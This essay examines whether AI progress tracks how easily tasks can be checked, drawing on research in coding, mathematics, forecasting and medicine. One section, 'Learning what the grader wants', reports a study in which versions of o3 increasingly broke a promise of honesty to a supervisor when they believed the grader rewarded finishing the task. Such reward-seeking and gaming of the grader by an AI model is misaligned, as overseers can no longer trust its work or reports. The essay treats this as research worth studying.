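"Hard to check" covers several problems, and we shouldn't expect AI to solve them all at the same time. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) separates checks that take few resources from those that take many, and sets aside tasks with no objective standard, such as judging a painting. At least two more distinctions matter for software.

Some tasks are hard to check only because the check is expensive. Testing whether a large program keeps working under an unusual load may take a thousand rented computers, but everyone will accept the result. Developers can pay for these checks, so such tasks will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-check ones.

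Other checks are slow. Wei's example is a novel diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. More computing power does not shorten the test, but someone can record the result when it eventually arrives. Similarly, a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, and a strategy memo that nobody could grade when it was written may be fairly easy to grade six months later.

Contested tasks have no such answer to wait for. Two good engineers can disagree about whether a design is elegant, and still disagree ten years later, so these tasks fail Wei's first condition. But the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, treats checking as easy where human judgement is the ground truth, and hard where the answer depends on facts about the world. On this view, it is easier to check whether patients like the look of the cancellation page than whether the page reduces missed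 appointments. A developer can ask fifty patients, or train a model to predict what they would say. Either method produces a reward for pleasing people, and whether that is good enough depends on why the clinic wanted the page.

Other tasks need an expert to check them. Someone who has never maintained a large program doesn't know what questions to ask about one. Companies can hire experts to grade a model's attempts, but experts are scarce and slow, and they may struggle once the model's answers go beyond their own knowledge.

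These distinctions help clarify a doubt that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed on a podcast. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes Amodei as 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Much of his remaining uncertainty concerns unverifiable tasks, such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method) and writing a novel. These tasks are unverifiable in different ways. A Mars plan is hugely expensive to test, with few chances to try again. A method like CRISPR takes a lot of laboratory work to confirm, but other laboratories can repeat the work. Only the novel is mainly a matter of taste, and a trainer could still collect readers' opinions.

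### Wentworth's objection

Wei's rule applies only to tasks whose answers are easy to check. That may not include most work, because checking something is not always easier than making it, as John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He attributes the intuition that checking is easier to a biased sample. Computer scientists often think about problems in the class NP, which are, roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

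The best reply in the discussion under the post is that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. A customer can delegate work as long as the worker can produce something both good and easy to check.

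Checking works less well when the worker is, in effect, looking for the checker's blind spots. A defender of Wentworth's post argues that secure software is easier to write than to verify, because a verifier has to rule out every possible attack. The reply is that an alleged weakness is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so AI reviewers can help find weaknesses. Another commenter answers that confirming individual weaknesses never establishes that none are left.

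Reinforcement learning creates some of this pressure unintentionally, since training favours whatever passes the check. Maintainability is also hard to verify for the same reason as security. A reviewer can show that a design is bad by naming one likely change that would be hard to make, but would have to consider all the likely changes to show that it is good. Software teams rarely need a guarantee, though. If reviewers can reliably catch the worst designs and send back anything they don't understand, a model trained on their decisions could still learn a good deal. Wentworth's argument is a strong objection to assuming that checks will be easy to find, but a weak objection to Wei's rule, which already assumes an easy check.

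### Making a task checkable

People can often make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand. Wei gives two examples, an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Sometimes this work helps only in part. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but it may leave out a correct answer.

The idea has a precedent in factories. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's observation that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility, so a machine that could not handle a cluttered workshop may work well on an assembly line. AI companies now do something similar for office work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat account and coding tools, where an agent can practise a whole white-collar job.

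Such an environment costs money to build however often the developer uses it, so building one pays only for tasks that people perform on a large scale. It pays less when wages are low, and some of the highest-scoring occupations in the index are among the lower-paid. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index shows where reinforcement learning can work, while labour costs and investment determine when it is used. A well-paid, common task with a mediocre check may therefore be automated before a rare one with a perfect check. Checks also matter outside training. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes a paper that ties AI's economic value to whether people can verify its output.

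Checkability can also change as models improve. The blog post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave the same research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest models got nowhere near a correct result. There was nothing in their work to check, and an observer could easily have concluded that the task was impossible to verify. Finer measurement showed steady progress, whereas rating each result only as useful or useless would have shown a sudden jump. This is only one task, but it shows the risk of calling a task uncheckable because early attempts were bad. Cunningham adds that models may be relatively better referees than authors. If so, they could help build some of the missing checks, though a model would referee poorly if it shared the author's blind spots.

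### A late task or a permanent exception

Wei's rule is about which tasks AI will solve early, and it does not imply that AI will never solve the rest. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that everything can eventually be automated, that verifiability mainly sets the order, and that nothing fundamental stops developers from training for taste.

Farboodi and colleagues show that a lasting exception is at least possible in theory. In the simplest version of their model, where data from one task are no help with another, the economy automates fully in the long run if

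$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily one can replace another, and $\eta$ determines how strongly extra data raise a machine's productivity. If $\eta$ were 0.5, the threshold for $\sigma$ would be 2. The economy has to keep doing tasks with little data when other tasks are poor substitutes for them, so their data build up. If substitution is easy, investment can keep flowing to the tasks that already have plenty of data, and the others may never catch up.

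If data spill over between tasks, directly or through intermediate tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever the values of $\sigma$ and $\eta$. Even then, automation is slow when the stock of capital is fixed, and people keep a long tail of tasks that machines could do but people do more cheaply. So if people were still making design decisions in 2040, that would not show that AI was incapable of making them.

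The model assumes that doing a task produces useful data about it. For the clinic's architecture, that would require someone to record the alternatives the team considered and how much work the chosen design later caused. Few teams keep such records, and without them another decade of software development would add little evidence about which designs were right.

Wei's rule is therefore not enough to support the claim of a permanent limit. That claim also requires that nobody can build a good enough check for design at an acceptable cost, and that models cannot learn design from other training. If checkability only affects the order in which tasks are automated, models should get noticeably better at architecture soon after developers start rewarding them over long series of changes. They might improve sooner if skill learned from tests carries over.

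## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to judgement

### From one checkable task to another

Training on one kind of checkable task often improves results on other kinds. *SWE-RL* (2025), an early example, trained a language model on the recorded history of open-source software projects. The model wrote a patch for each reported problem, and a fixed rule scored the patch by its similarity to the one the developers had used. The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also improved on five kinds of task it wasn't trained on, including mathematics, code reasoning and general language understanding.

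A similarity score contains some information about design that a test result lacks. If the clinic's engineers had put the two-hour limit in one place, a patch that repeated it in eleven places would resemble theirs less and score lower. But a better patch that looked different would also score lower. The five tasks that improved all have known answers, so they can't show whether the model's judgement improved too.

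Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, ran a newer experiment with a much stronger model. They work for Surge AI, the company that supplied the training tasks. They took Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model already specialised for programming, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Hidden checks graded each attempt, and the reward was

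$$R = g \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

where $F_j$ is the result of check $j$ on the requested behaviour and $N$ is the number of such checks. The gate $g$ is 1 if every test of the software's existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements gets 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks an old feature gets nothing.

The trained model did better on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried:

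| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix issues across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Add features to existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
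| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The last row, SWE-Marathon, is the most interesting because its tasks are much longer than anything in the training. Experts estimate that some would take a person up to 400 hours. It is also the least certain result, since the benchmark has 20 tasks and the model went from solving one to solving five. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark once, and Surge AI has an obvious interest in showing that its training tasks work. But the pooled improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appears on the benchmarks published after the company had collected its training data.

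Mehta and colleagues also compared pairs of attempts to see what had changed. Before the extra training, most of the model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of its target tests. The model would drop a requirement, test only the cases its code already handled, break something that used to work, or check its result against an unverified assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. For example, it based its tests on the written request instead of its own code, and it built a reference answer when none existed. The researchers conclude that the model mainly carried over a way of finishing work, because it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

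Deciding what to check without an answer key takes some judgement, so this is modest evidence that skill from checkable tasks carries over. But the pairs the researchers read all came from tasks the model had learned to solve, so we can't tell from them how common the new habits are elsewhere. All six benchmarks also mark the finished software with automatic checks. An agent with these habits would be more likely to notice that the clinic's request mentions patients who book ninety minutes ahead, but it might be no better at judging whether the clinic needed a cancel button.

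Training in one subject can also improve a model's skill in another. Mehta and colleagues report that a model their group trained on office work, with no software tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. They also cite a finding by Huan and colleagues that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers to other fields better than imitation training on the same problems. If training on office work improves programming, training on programming probably improves design at least somewhat. The size of that effect is still unknown, because these experiments measure transfer with the same kind of check used in training.

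### New ability or steadier ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that more reliable use explains much of the gain on reasoning tasks. As Mehta and colleagues summarise the argument, training concentrates probability on solutions the original model could already produce.

The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it cannot separate the two. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

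$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises thirtyfold on a problem the model could already solve. The rise from 0.0% to 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4 may not reflect new ability, because one run of the original model could easily miss tasks that it solves one time in fifty.

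One reason to take this view seriously is that reinforcement learning works by strengthening what the model has already done, so it has nothing to strengthen if no attempt succeeds. Mehta and colleagues calculate that when a task has a 5% pass rate and the reward is pass or fail, every attempt gets the same reward in 66% of groups of eight, which leaves the model no difference to learn from.

But the two kinds of gain become harder to tell apart over a long training run. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. Both occur once in 10,000 attempts, so a trainer may never see the full solution. If partial credit raises the rate of the first step to 90%, both occur about once in 111 attempts, and the trainer can start rewarding the whole solution. It seems fair to call the result a new ability, even though the model could already do each part.

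The dispute affects what developers would have to do to improve long-term judgement. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on many design discussions, code reviews and accounts of failed projects. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, the model may be able to identify eleven copies of a rule as bad design and still write them, because the tests never penalised them. A fairly small amount of the right feedback might then correct much of this behaviour, but the model's judgement would be limited to roughly what it learned from people's writing. To go further, as models have in mathematics, it would need a reward that could identify a better design than any in its training data, and such a reward is much harder to build.

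### Rewarding what tests miss

Developers have several ways to score qualities that a test cannot detect. The simplest is a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the clinic's cancellation feature, an expert might list four: the limit is stored in one place, the rule is in the booking module, no unused code remains, and a patient who tries to cancel too late sees an explanation. A grading model reads each attempt and marks each criterion as met or not. An attempt that meets three of the four gets 0.75, and the training step then works as it does with tests.

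Rubrics can produce large gains. An earlier project by Mehta's group rewarded a model according to the share of expert-written criteria its answer met. The model's score on one measure of following instructions through a long conversation rose by 22.1 percentage points, although the training used only single exchanges. However, instruction-following is close to an ideal subject for a rubric because someone has already written down what the answer should contain. Rubrics are less suited to taste, which is by definition whatever the expert couldn't write down.

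Pairwise comparison, the method behind RLHF, gets round this because an engineer only has to pick the better of two attempts. A common way to turn such choices into scores assumes that attempt A beats attempt B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores to be estimated. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Comparisons still provide a signal when all eight attempts pass their tests. But eight attempts make 28 pairs, and a complete ranking doesn't reveal whether even the best attempt is any good. The engineer is also comparing the code as it looks today. If a layered, elaborate design impresses reviewers and later proves a nuisance, the comparisons will teach the model to write elaborate designs.

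A reward model can stand in for the engineers, but a fixed one becomes less reliable as the main model is optimised against it. *RLAnything* (2026) tries to address this by updating the reward model and the practice environment while the main model trains. Each addition improved the main model's results, and the full system made substantial gains on unfamiliar tasks. The experiments include operating a computer desktop and acting in a simulated household, where the outcome of an episode eventually shows whether the agent completed its task. That outcome helps keep the reward model accurate as it changes. A reward model for software architecture would have no such outcome to learn from unless somebody supplied one.

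Simulated maintenance is an attempt to supply it. In the multi-step environments described earlier, an agent has to keep changing code that it wrote itself. A trainer could also hand the code to a second agent that stays the same throughout training:

1. The first agent builds the cancellation feature, and the usual tests run.
2. The second agent receives the code and a series of later requests, such as the surgical department's 48-hour limit.
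3. The training software records which changes work and how much computing each one takes.
4. The first agent's reward combines its own test results with those of the second agent.

This penalises a tangled design within hours instead of years. The gate that Mehta and colleagues use does this in part, since it penalises an agent for breaking what earlier programmers built, but it doesn't affect whether the agent's own additions are easy to change. However, the size of the penalty depends on who does the maintenance. An agent can find and edit eleven copies of a rule in seconds, so a tangle that would take a person a day may barely slow it down. A small penalty may be right if agents are going to maintain the system anyway, but a firm whose engineers still have to understand it would want a different second agent, or a person.

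### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained with any of these rewards may be learning to do good work, or it may be learning to find out what the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart, and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

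Their method changes those beliefs while keeping the task the same. They write one set of fictional documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second set in which the preferences are swapped. They train a separate copy of the model on each set, then give both copies a task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A model that cared only about what its developers wanted would follow the leadership's preference in both cases.

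Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about what the grader rewarded therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

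A similar trend appeared in coding style, even on trivial questions such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the effect changed comparatively little. So the model was apparently not just becoming more responsive to everything it had read.

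OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and the strength of the trend varies between evaluations. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But the method compares two copies with matched documents, so a side effect common to both doesn't explain the gap between them.

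If this is part of what carries over from checkable tasks, it's a particular problem for judgement. Writing working code is usually the easiest way to satisfy a good test suite, but when a reviewer can't foresee next year's changes, the easiest way to win approval may be to write a convincing account of why the design will cope with them. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker with a flawed grader to pursue what looks correct over what is correct. A more hopeful possibility is that a model that works hard to predict what an excellent engineer would approve of may pick up much of that engineer's taste, though it would still share the engineer's blind spots.

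Broader training might not help. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so more reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to discover it. In a mathematical treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Training on many kinds of task is also the obvious way to help useful skills carry over to new tasks, so developers may get more reward-seeking along with more transferable skills.

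### METR's update of November 2026

The most direct comparison between checkable work and judgement comes from METR, which has now tested models on both. Its main measure, the time horizon, covers the checkable side. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They run each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fit a curve for the chance of success. In its simplest form, the curve is

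$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks and does not measure how long the model works, which is usually much less.

Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons on these largely checkable tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. The older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

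Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. It remains untested whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results. A doubling also may not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

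A 27-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours of work. METR's testers start with little or no background, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR (2026) adds that most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, and calls speculating about horizons of months or years "fraught" for this and other reasons. Earlier follow-up work by METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an algorithm, so some attempts that pass the automatic check are not good enough overall.

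METR's new judgement tasks have no automatic check. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. This is a fair stand-in for product judgement, since thinking of an evaluation worth running is much harder than writing one that runs. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, retelling a report in MIT Technology Review, says the models did worse than humans at this.

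The two results on evaluation design given earlier seem to conflict. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, yet rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, just above the bar. These could both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a design can be competent but not one METR needs, or if the two results cover different models. Either way, models are much worse at evaluation design than one might expect from a 27-hour horizon.

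It is harder to say that what is missing is judgement. People at METR know which evaluations the organisation has tried, what went wrong with them and what it wants to learn next. A gifted outside researcher would lack that knowledge too, so the most informative comparison would be with skilled people who have never worked there. The philosophy task does have a human comparison, but no program can determine how good a philosophical argument is. A model's score therefore presumably depends on agreement with some group of people, and a model with unusual but sound views would do badly.

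OpenAI's internal results are also hard to explain by a simple division into checkable and uncheckable work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a finished model for its users, and engineers can test its speed and whether its output is right. Watching over a training run seems to leave more to the observer's discretion. If only checkability mattered, one would expect the opposite results. The complexity of the coding tasks may explain much of this, since a task can be hard even when there is a good test for it.

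The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is also too big for poor judgement alone to explain. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in the human times can't explain the gap either, since the largest that ErnestScribbler considers changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Missing context and the other causes mentioned earlier probably contribute, but nobody has yet separated their effects from those of poor judgement.

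### How fast judgement is improving

Judgement scores have risen considerably, at least for evaluation design, from clearly below METR's bar to just above it within a year. This counts against the idea that training on checkable tasks leaves judgement unchanged, although better general training or rewards aimed at judgement could also have caused the rise.

Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a rate of progress. Over the same year, a doubling time of 3.6 months would have lengthened time horizons about tenfold, but there is no way to tell whether crossing the bar is more or less progress than that, so the judgement gap could have narrowed, widened or stayed the same. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative evaluations, thinks a fuller understanding will take much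 more work.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, finds that progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have had the same boost. If so, the gap could have widened for a time even as both kinds of skill improved every year. If judgement does follow with a delay, the ratings should keep climbing even when developers add no new rewards for it. To test that, researchers could give the same design tasks to successive models, mix in answers from people, and hide from the graders which model produced each answer. Reward-seeking would complicate the result, because a model that was better at guessing what METR's researchers like would also get higher marks. The safest check would be to run some of the proposed evaluations and see whether researchers learn anything from them.

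## Evidence from mathematics, forecasting, medicine and other fields

Wei's rule covers every kind of task, so it can be tested in other fields. If it is right, AI should do better where people can check success quickly, cheaply and reliably than where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of opinion.

### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs have about the best check there is. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from what came before. Somebody first has to write the proof in the program's formal language, but checking it then takes little effort and leaves little room for argument.

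Progress has been as fast as Wei's rule would suggest. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Translating known proofs into formal language has also become faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. By November, its model Fable 5.2 had repeated the work in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable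 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026).

A proof assistant such as Lean doesn't check everything mathematicians care about, though. It will accept a proof of a dull theorem, or of a statement subtly different from the one the author intended. It also can't check whether a proof gives proper credit to earlier work. A committee of outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues complain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it doesn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

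First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) measures correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Five AI systems each had one attempt at ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, and about 30 expert referees marked the answers. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system scored six out of ten in the previous round, in June. That result predates the autumn's proofs and is probably a poor guide to current models. Exposition matters more now that AI can write proofs faster than people can read them, and conference organisers already face a flood of submissions.

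People still choose most of the mathematical problems that models work on. The theorems above were famous long before any model worked on them, so no model had to judge whether they were worth proving. It's unclear how well a model would judge this, because hardly anyone has scored models on choosing research questions, apart from tests like METR's evaluation-design task. Mathematics is therefore strong evidence that a good way to check results speeds up automation, but only weak evidence that automation is slower without one.

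### Forecasting

Anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened, but the event may be months away. If slow feedback were enough to keep models weak, they should forecast much worse than good human forecasters.

Until recently, bots were worse at forecasting than professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of its ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

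The best human forecasters still have an edge over bots. In Metaculus's individual ranking for the summer, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. A bot team's result also depends on which bots are in it, and a team of all 274 lost by 12.08 points. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus formed the spring bot team from the top ten bots on the leaderboard. Choosing a team after the results are in inflates its score, at least if the leaderboard includes the questions used for the comparison.

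Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, puts the best models roughly level with them. Critics doubt that this shows much skill. *The Copier Line* looks at questions that come with a market price and finds that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than that price, while none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever they move. It cites a case where superforecasters barely reacted to the news, because the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, and were right. Good Judgment sells its superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is correct that the test questions are short-term and so don't show whether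 models can forecast five years ahead. Still, AI's results on short-term questions have clearly improved since 2025, when the Metaculus bots were losing by 20 points.

Slow feedback is less of an obstacle here because a great many questions have already resolved. A developer can train on them like this:

1. Take an old question, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and turn it into an event that either happened or did not.
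2. Give the model only material from before the outcome.
3. Ask it for a probability, $p$.
4. Compute a reward from what happened.

A suitable reward is

$$R = 1 - (p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for something that happened earns 0.96, and a forecast of 20% earns 0.36. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average reward is

$$1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2$$

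Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it disappears when $p = q$. A model trained to maximize this reward will therefore learn to report its actual probability estimate, unless it has access to the outcome. That is a real risk, since the outcome may appear in its earlier training data or in a web search. Individual outcomes are also noisy, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so the method needs many questions.

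Old records help much less with the clinic's choice between a cancel button and a text reminder, because they can't show how the option it rejected would have worked. Forecasts of Tesla's deliveries don't have this problem, since the forecasts didn't affect how many cars Tesla delivered. Software design may fall in between. A trainer could use the history of thousands of projects to reward a model for forecasting how much work each module would later need, although projects with good designs also tend to differ in other ways, such as having better engineers.

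It isn't clear how much of the recent improvement came from this sort of training. Lightning Rod sells a small forecasting model that customers can train for particular subjects, and in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) the company puts it close to human superforecasters. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, mainly credits the research that models do. Only a year earlier, he had written that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than people's, but in half an hour they can do research that would take him a week, such as reading election results in Amharic. This lets them use historical frequencies where a person has to rely on a feel for how things tend to go. If he is right, models can sometimes do without a kind of judgement that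 people need, although people still have to decide which questions matter and what to do about the answers.

### Medicine and laboratory science

A diagnosis is quick to check if somebody already knows the answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of such cases, published in *Science* in October. An AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

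Most people would say it takes clinical judgement to decide what to ask next and which test is worth ordering, so these results are evidence against the idea that models are weak at judgement in general. They are still compatible with Wei's rule, because each case has a recorded answer.

Simulation makes the task easier in several ways. A published case usually has a settled diagnosis, which some real patients never get. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too ill to describe it, and a doctor in the room may notice something that nobody would think to ask about. A generalist with a baffling case would also normally call a specialist. A test that ends at the diagnosis can't show whether patients would recover sooner, which takes longer to find out and depends on many other things.

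People still examine patients, agree treatment with them and take responsibility for it. Doctors have kept their jobs even where AI has long had a clear task, such as reading scans. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them, contrary to an AI pioneer's prediction.

Laboratory science has reliable checks, but they take time and materials. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins to attach to particular targets. Linford reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026) that of 322 tested in the laboratory, 35 (11%) attached. That may be a very useful rate, but finding those 35 required making and testing the other 287 too. Attaching to a target is also only an early requirement for a working drug.

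A survey suggests that such tests are becoming a bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. On average, they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. This is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it, because the figures are the scientists' own impressions and backlogs might have grown without AI, since hypotheses usually take less work to produce than to test.

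The survey also fits Wei's rule imperfectly, because coming up with hypotheses appears to be among the steps that got easier, even though a new hypothesis can't be checked quickly. It is unclear from the backlog whether the extra hypotheses are any good.

### Books and taste

There is no agreed test of a book's quality, although sales and readers' ratings are a rough substitute. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that as language models spread, the number of new books rose sharply and their average quality fell. This would be expected if AI makes writing easier without making it better, but the average can fall even while the number of good books rises. Suppose 100 releases include 10 good ones, and easier writing raises the total to 300, of which 15 are good. The share of good books falls from 10% to 5%, but readers gain five good books if they can find them. The average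 also depends heavily on what people choose to publish, so it doesn't measure the best that a model can write.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), by Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives a detailed example of a model's taste. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's published scholarship and built a website covering the 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors in it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes when he complained, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

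Mollick is unsure whether this was poor taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. One person's trials can't settle that, but they are consistent with the idea that models may be better at judging quality than their work shows until someone asks for it. If so, they lack the ability to tell when their work isn't good enough.

Mollick told the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter telling equipment sellers which local governments were planning projects. The model estimated the plan's chance of success at 20–40%, and Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it. He ended the trial before anyone could see whether the business made money, so he could judge only how plausible the plan looked.

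### Professional work across occupations

Several groups now grade AI on whole pieces of professional work, which should be a better guide to jobs than exam questions. Their results differ widely. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's in 44 occupations. When it appeared in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, built from freelance projects, appeared a month later, and the best agent scored 2.5%.

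The projects explain part of the difference. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 240 real commissions in 23 fields, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and sound production. They took the original freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, about six times the best original score from less than a year earlier. Newer models have come out since.

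Wei's rule could explain the low level, since the check takes a skilled person and professional software. The evaluators also tried an AI judge, which they had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

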